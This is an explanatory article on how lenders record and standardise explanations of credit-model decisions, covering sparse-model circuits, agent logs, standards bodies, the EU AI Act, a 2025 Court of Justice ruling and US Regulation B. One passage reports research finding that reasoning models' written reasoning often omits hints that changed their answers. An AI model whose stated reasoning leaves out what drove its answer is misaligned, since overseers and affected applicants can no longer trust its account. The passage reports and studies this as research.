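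The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. The model later attends to that mark and copies its type, and a person can check every step of this process.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and the model did so. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An explanation that correctly predicts a new failure is much better supported than one that merely looks reasonable. However, the team studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

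Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Rudin's case for trying the interpretable model first depends on the loss of accuracy being small, so it is much weaker for language models, at least with this method.

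The team also tried to explain an ordinary model using a sparse one, trained alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. This is again post hoc explanation, because the sparse model is only a readable copy of the ordinary one. A stored bridge would also depend on one specific checkpoint of each model.

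A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The results are available on a public website. However, the same weight can contribute differently to different circuits, so a list of explained weights doesn't explain a model's answer.

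### Written reasoning and agent logs

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An agent, a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task, also leaves a log of its actions. The written reasoning and the log are both easier to store and read than 4,096 activations per token, and a lender should keep them.

The log is good evidence of what happened. It might show that the agent opened the applicant's credit file at 10:42, received a record with two missed payments and recommended a refusal. If the agent cited a bankruptcy but never opened a file that mentioned one, the log would show the mistake. But the log can't show how much the missed payments affected the recommendation.

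A language model produces its written reasoning in the same way as any other text. The reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer or include a reason that had no effect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer apply, but a lender can't assume that its own model's reasoning is complete.

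Reasoning text is part of the computation in the sense that the model reads it while writing the answer. An analyst can test how much the text matters by changing a sentence and letting the model continue. If the reasoning cites missed payments in recommending that credit be refused, the analyst can also remove them from the credit file and rerun the whole task, several times if the model's answers vary. If the model still recommends refusal every time, the missed payments weren't necessary for that recommendation, however prominent they were in the reasoning. Both tests need the original checkpoint, instructions, files and settings.

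## Why no common standard has emerged

If a lender moved its explanations from MLflow to Snowflake, it would have to write its own program to convert the old ones. An auditor who visited ten lenders might have to learn ten layouts. A common standard would save both of them this work. It would need four parts:

1. a **record format**, which fixes the fields and their units, so that nobody reads a debt contribution of +0.61 in log-odds as a probability;
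2. a **link to the exact model version**, such as a hash of the model file;
3. an **interface**, or set of requests that every product answers in the same way, for example to return a stored explanation or to compute it again;
4. a **conformance test**, which shows whether a product meets the other three requirements.

To test a product, someone could give it faulty records and see whether it rejects them. In the earlier invented record, the base value and contributions add up to −0.20, which gives a default probability of 45%. If a typing error changed debt's contribution from +0.61 to +0.16, the total would be −0.65 and the probability 34%. That is still above the lender's 30% limit, so the refusal would look right. A product that met the standard would flag the record because 34% doesn't match the model's recorded score of 45%.

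### Guides and vocabularies

Standards bodies have published several documents on explainability, but these are mostly guidance. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). It sets out what ten kinds of stakeholder want from explanations, describes explainability at each stage of a system's life, and classifies explanation methods. It has no heading for a record format or a conformance test. The catalogue of methods takes up about 25 pages, while deployment, monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement together get less than two.

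A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as a "rationale" or a "justification", expressed so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies something that affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for the decision, whether or not it played any part. This could cause trouble for a lender. If a model refused someone a loan because of missed payments, without using their income, a letter citing low income could still count as an explanation, provided that low income was enough to justify refusal.

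The engineering association IEEE planned something closer to a standard. Its *Standard for XAI* (2021), the plan for project P2976, called for an XML schema (a machine-readable definition of a file's structure) and requirements that a system must meet to count as explainable. About 20 people were to finish by July 2024 but missed that date. In November 2025, IEEE approved a new plan, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its scope keeps the requirements but no longer mentions a schema, and the working group lists no published standard.

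Even the original schema would have described only what makes a system partly or fully explainable, so it would not have given lenders a format for recording the explanation of a single decision.

IEEE's guide 2894 (2024) covers the architecture of explainable systems, the types of method and how to evaluate them. AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry *Life Cycle Processes and Quality Requirements* (2023) states that an earlier guide "is not a requirements specification". ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) gives organisations a shared vocabulary for the information they disclose about a system. These documents can help a lender plan its explanations, but two lenders could follow all of them and still be unable to read each other's files without help.

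### Model cards and bills of materials

Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents describing a model's intended use, training data and performance for different groups of people. A card can identify the model version, but each model has only one card, so it has no place for the reasons a lender gave to one applicant.

A machine-learning bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a system's components, comes closer to a common standard. Two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can identify models and datasets by hash. Both have published schemas, so a program can check whether a file is valid. A lender could use either format to list the explainer and its background data with the model they belong to.

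Neither format has a structure for recording one applicant's feature contributions. Version 3.0 of SPDX has a field for how a model's results can be explained, but it takes free text, so the word "SHAP" would be a valid entry. Still, the formats show that competing companies can agree on how to describe a model. A standard for explanations could refer to a bill of materials for the shared files and add a small record for each decision.

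### Do most pipelines lack this infrastructure?

Claims that most pipelines lack explainability by design are easier to find than measurements of how many do. For example, Hossain and colleagues write that teams normally produce SHAP and LIME results as standalone documents instead of versioned artefacts in a model registry, but they give no figures.

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review from Lund University, covers 219 peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025. The reviewers searched Google Scholar for words such as "explainable" combined with the name of a pipeline task, such as "clustering", and screened the first ten pages of results for each search.

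Most of the papers reviewed dealt with explanations at a single stage of the pipeline and did not connect them with another stage. A team could make such a connection by, for example, retraining a model when a feature's importance falls sharply after release. Papers on monitoring often implied a connection of this kind, but few built one.

The reviewers also compared the papers with the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act. They found no systematic logging, and they describe most of the explanations as "ephemeral", meaning that nobody logged or reused them. They found no lasting storage of explanations even in work on transparency for users, which matched the Act best.

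The search method may have exaggerated the separation between stages. A search for "explainable clustering" will mostly find papers about clustering, whose authors had no reason to build a model registry. Leaving out papers that were not peer reviewed may also have excluded engineering work. The reviewers judged the papers qualitatively and gave no percentages for these findings. Most of the papers predate the AI Act, so their authors were not trying to meet its requirements.

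More importantly, these are research papers, and a bank may store its explanations carefully without publishing anything about it. Surveys of practice give only indirect evidence. In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues reported on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanations did so to help their own engineers debug models rather than to inform the people affected. Once engineers have fixed a bug, they have little reason to keep the explanation for eighteen months.

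Explanation methods have since become common in finance. In a 2024 Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of UK financial firms, most of those using AI reported using some explanation method. But a firm can run SHAP without storing the result with its background data and model version. Labarta and colleagues cite an industry survey in which lack of transparency was the second most commonly reported AI risk, but was not among the risks organisations most often tried to reduce. SE-ML recommends storing explanations at every training run, but marks the practice as "not ranked" and gives no adoption figures.

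The claim is probably true, but it has not been measured. None of the common tools saves a complete record by default, so a company would have to build the missing parts itself. There is little sign in the research that many have. A better survey would have companies pick a decision from eighteen months ago and try to reproduce its explanation.

### Disagreement over what makes an explanation correct

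Researchers disagree about how to test whether an explanation is correct, which has been proposed as one reason no common standard exists. Popular explainers often contradict each other, and the Lund reviewers found that few papers checked whether explanations matched the model's internal reasoning. The draft of TS 6254 defines a measure called "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes that an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions. But an explanation can predict every decision and still give the wrong reasons, as Rudin argues about models that copy other models.

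A record format doesn't need such a test, however. PROV, the web standard for provenance, can describe where a credit record came from even if the record is wrong. A format for explanations could similarly record which version of SHAP and which background data a lender used, and others could judge whether those were good choices.

PMML, a format for moving models between programs, has provided part of a standard for explaining scorecard decisions since 2011. A PMML file can attach a reason code to each row of points, give a baseline score for each feature, and specify how to rank the reasons. Two programs that read the same file should therefore give an applicant the same reasons in the same order. The format's designers didn't first have to prove that these were the best possible reasons. PMML is only part of a standard because it describes the scorecard and not each decision.

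The disagreement is a more convincing reason for the slow progress of P2976. The project has to decide which systems count as explainable, which requires taking a position on what makes an explanation good.

### Different outputs and computing costs

Explanation methods also produce different kinds of output. ISO/IEC lists numbers, pictures, text, structured explanations, examples and interactive tools. No single set of columns would suit all of these, but much of the record would be the same for every method. The model version, the applicant's figures, the preprocessing, the time and the recipient don't depend on whether the lender used SHAP or a counterfactual. A standard could fix those fields and add a section for each method:

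| Method | Fields specific to the method |
|---|---|
| **SHAP** | Version of the calculation, background data, output scale, base value, contribution of each feature |
| **LIME** | Neighbourhood width, seed, coefficients, how well the simple model fitted |
| **Counterfactual search** | Distance measure, features allowed to change, changed application, model's score for it |
| **Scorecard** | Points for each feature, reference used to rank the reasons |

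This would work well for most loan models. Interactive explanations are harder because the record would have to include each step the user took. Explanations of language models need different fields, such as the prompt and the layer. These difficulties are good reasons to start with tabular data, but they don't explain why tabular data still have no standard.

Another proposed reason is the amount of computation that explanations require, which varies widely. When Hossain and colleagues timed SHAP on a sample of 300 people, it took about 34 times as long for a random forest as for XGBoost. Labarta and colleagues note that the computation required can differ between methods by orders of magnitude, while someone exploring a model interactively needs an answer within about a second.

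Cost doesn't explain why lenders that have already paid to compute explanations save them in different layouts. The explanations take up little storage, and using common field names would add almost nothing to the cost. A high cost could, however, persuade a lender not to explain every decision.

### Researchers and their incentives

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* attributes the separation between stages partly to researchers. Specialists in data engineering, machine learning and MLOps work apart, and academic incentives favour new methods over work that joins existing ones. The benefits of long-term oversight are also hard to measure in an experiment. The paper presents these as likely reasons but doesn't test them. It also lists the lack of standard formats as a cause, but using that to explain why there is no common standard would be circular.

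Researchers have worked on whole systems, but none of their designs has become the common one, perhaps because publishing a new design earns more credit than adopting someone else's. According to Labarta and colleagues, Core and others described a modular architecture in 2006 that separated a system's reasoning from its logging and its interaction with users. A later proposal, ASCENT, provides a formal vocabulary for describing an AI system, its use and its explanation method, so that people can search for suitable solutions, but it doesn't cover how to run them. Labarta and colleagues then proposed an architecture of their own.

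Separate communities can agree on a standard when they have a practical reason to. Software security specialists and machine-learning engineers have different conferences and habits, yet bill-of-materials formats cover both software and models. Academic incentives may have slowed a standard for explanations, but companies could have written one without waiting for researchers.

### Weak commercial demand

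Companies have shown little interest in paying for a common standard. Google is closing its explanation service, and Microsoft has retired some of its explanation features. If engineers mainly use explanations for debugging, as Bhatt and colleagues found, a chart that lasts a few days is enough for them.

The withdrawals are ambiguous evidence, because customers may want explanations but see no reason to pay for them when SHAP and LIME are free. A free library can meet the demand for computing explanations but leave unmet any demand for storing them in a common format.

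The more fundamental reason seems to be that lenders seldom need to send explanations to another organisation's computer. US lenders report borrowers' payment histories to credit bureaus in a common format called Metro 2, because each bureau has to process files from thousands of lenders. But a refused applicant reads the explanation in a letter, and an auditor can examine one lender's files by hand. Each lender can manage with its own layout until somebody has to process explanations from many organisations at once.

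This would change if regulators asked lenders to submit explanation records for comparison, or if banks demanded them from their model suppliers. A large buyer could then insist on one layout, and its suppliers would have a reason to support it.

### The move to generative AI

The lack of a common standard predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so generative AI can't be the original cause, though it may have drawn engineers and money away from tabular models. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium was already asking in October 2018 whether the web needed a standard for explainable AI. When IEEE approved its project in February 2021, no standard yet existed for classifying products as explainable, according to the project's plan.

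Interest in chatbots could have caused later delays, but this has the least evidence of all the proposed causes. P2976 missed its 2024 deadline when that interest was high, although nothing in its plans links the two. ISO and IEC finished TS 6254 during the same period, so some groups were still working on explainability.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Customers have not demanded a common standard, but the law could create that demand. The AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Three of its articles directly concern explanations.

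Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention explanations. Elsewhere, the Act requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents already kept under financial law. If no other rule applied, a lender could delete its logs a year before the applicant's letter arrived.

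The EU AI Act has more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The logs must include when someone used the system, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A law can therefore specify what to record without choosing a method of explanation. Legislators could have written a similar list for credit decisions, with the model version, the applicant's figures and the background data.

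Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what a system's provider, which develops it, must give the deployer, which uses it. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A bank that buys a credit model should therefore be told how to interpret its scores. The article doesn't specify an explanation method, a level of faithfulness or a file format.

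Under Article 86, someone subject to a decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The article sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't state how many reasons to give or whether anyone must be able to reproduce them.

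A lender could meet these requirements with either a scorecard or an opaque model explained with SHAP, and store the records in any format. This flexibility is sensible in a law that covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, but it leaves the details to technical standards.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed those duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The delay gives standards committees more time, but it also makes compliance less urgent for lenders.

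### The draft logging standards

The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards. The requested subjects include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). If such a standard specified how to record explanations, many companies would probably adopt it.

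CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft on logging numbered prEN 18229-1, doesn't appear to cover explanations, since none of its headings concerns them. It requires providers to decide which events to log, and gives examples such as changes in a system's inputs, accuracy or security. It also has sections on storage, privacy and the events that help deployers monitor a system. Like the EU AI Act, it lists detailed fields for biometric identification.

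Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, traceability means that logs must allow an authority or provider to verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If a lender refuses an applicant, such logs might prove that version 12 of the loan model was running normally on the day of the decision, but they need not show why the model gave that person a 45% risk of default.

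The draft could still help with log retention. It requires providers to consider whether any harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible and, if so, to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace it to its source. A lender might argue that a refusal is reversible because the applicant can apply again, but an applicant who lost a house purchase because of the refusal would probably disagree.

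An international standard would supply some of the missing structure. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging* (2025), includes an information model, which sets out the kinds of information in a log and how they relate. This model is the closest any of these documents comes to a shared record format, but it covers events in general. The German standards body DIN describes the 2026 final draft on a page also titled *AI system logging*, which mentions common capabilities and requirements but no information model. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that the European draft refers to the international one, so a lender may need both.

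Neither standard was final in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described their progress. The wider programme is also late. In October 2025, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The European logging standard is now planned for publication on May 30, 2027, about six months before the rules for credit scoring apply.

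A separate European standard on transparency might deal with explanations more directly. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as still in development, along with one on human oversight.

### The EU Court of Justice on credit assessments

European applicants already have some rights that don't depend on the AI Act. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned a customer in Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

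The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

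A company that believes the information includes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A lender can't refuse to explain just because the model is confidential.

The ruling gives lenders a strong reason to keep old models, since a newer model can't show the procedure they applied. But the Court was deciding what a person is entitled to know and had no reason to specify how a company should store that information, so two lenders could both comply while keeping incompatible records.

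### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the notice can give the reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

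The commentary also deals with a question that SHAP users face when they choose background data. It describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to select its reasons. The lender can find the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that more points mean less risk:

| | Payment history | Debt |
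|---|---|---|
| **Applicant's points** | 20 | 30 |
| **Average of applicants who just passed** | 35 | 40 |
| **Shortfall** | 15 | 10 |
| **Average of all applicants** | 30 | 45 |
| **Shortfall** | 10 | 15 |

Payment history is the main reason under the first method, and debt is the main reason under the second. Both methods are acceptable, and so is any other that gives substantially similar results. An auditor therefore can't check the order of the reasons without knowing which group the lender used and what that group's averages were at the time.

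Regulation B's sample notices include boxes for common reasons, such as excessive obligations in relation to income. After half a century, these notices are the closest thing the US has to a common format for explaining a credit refusal. They standardise what the applicant reads, but have no fields for the model version or the reference group. This history suggests that a legal duty to explain is not enough to produce a technical standard.

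Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, including the information they used to evaluate the application and a copy of the notice. If a letter arrives after 18 months, the lender should still have the applicant's figures and the reasons it gave for the decision. But the regulation doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the model, the explainer or the background data, which an auditor would need to check those reasons.
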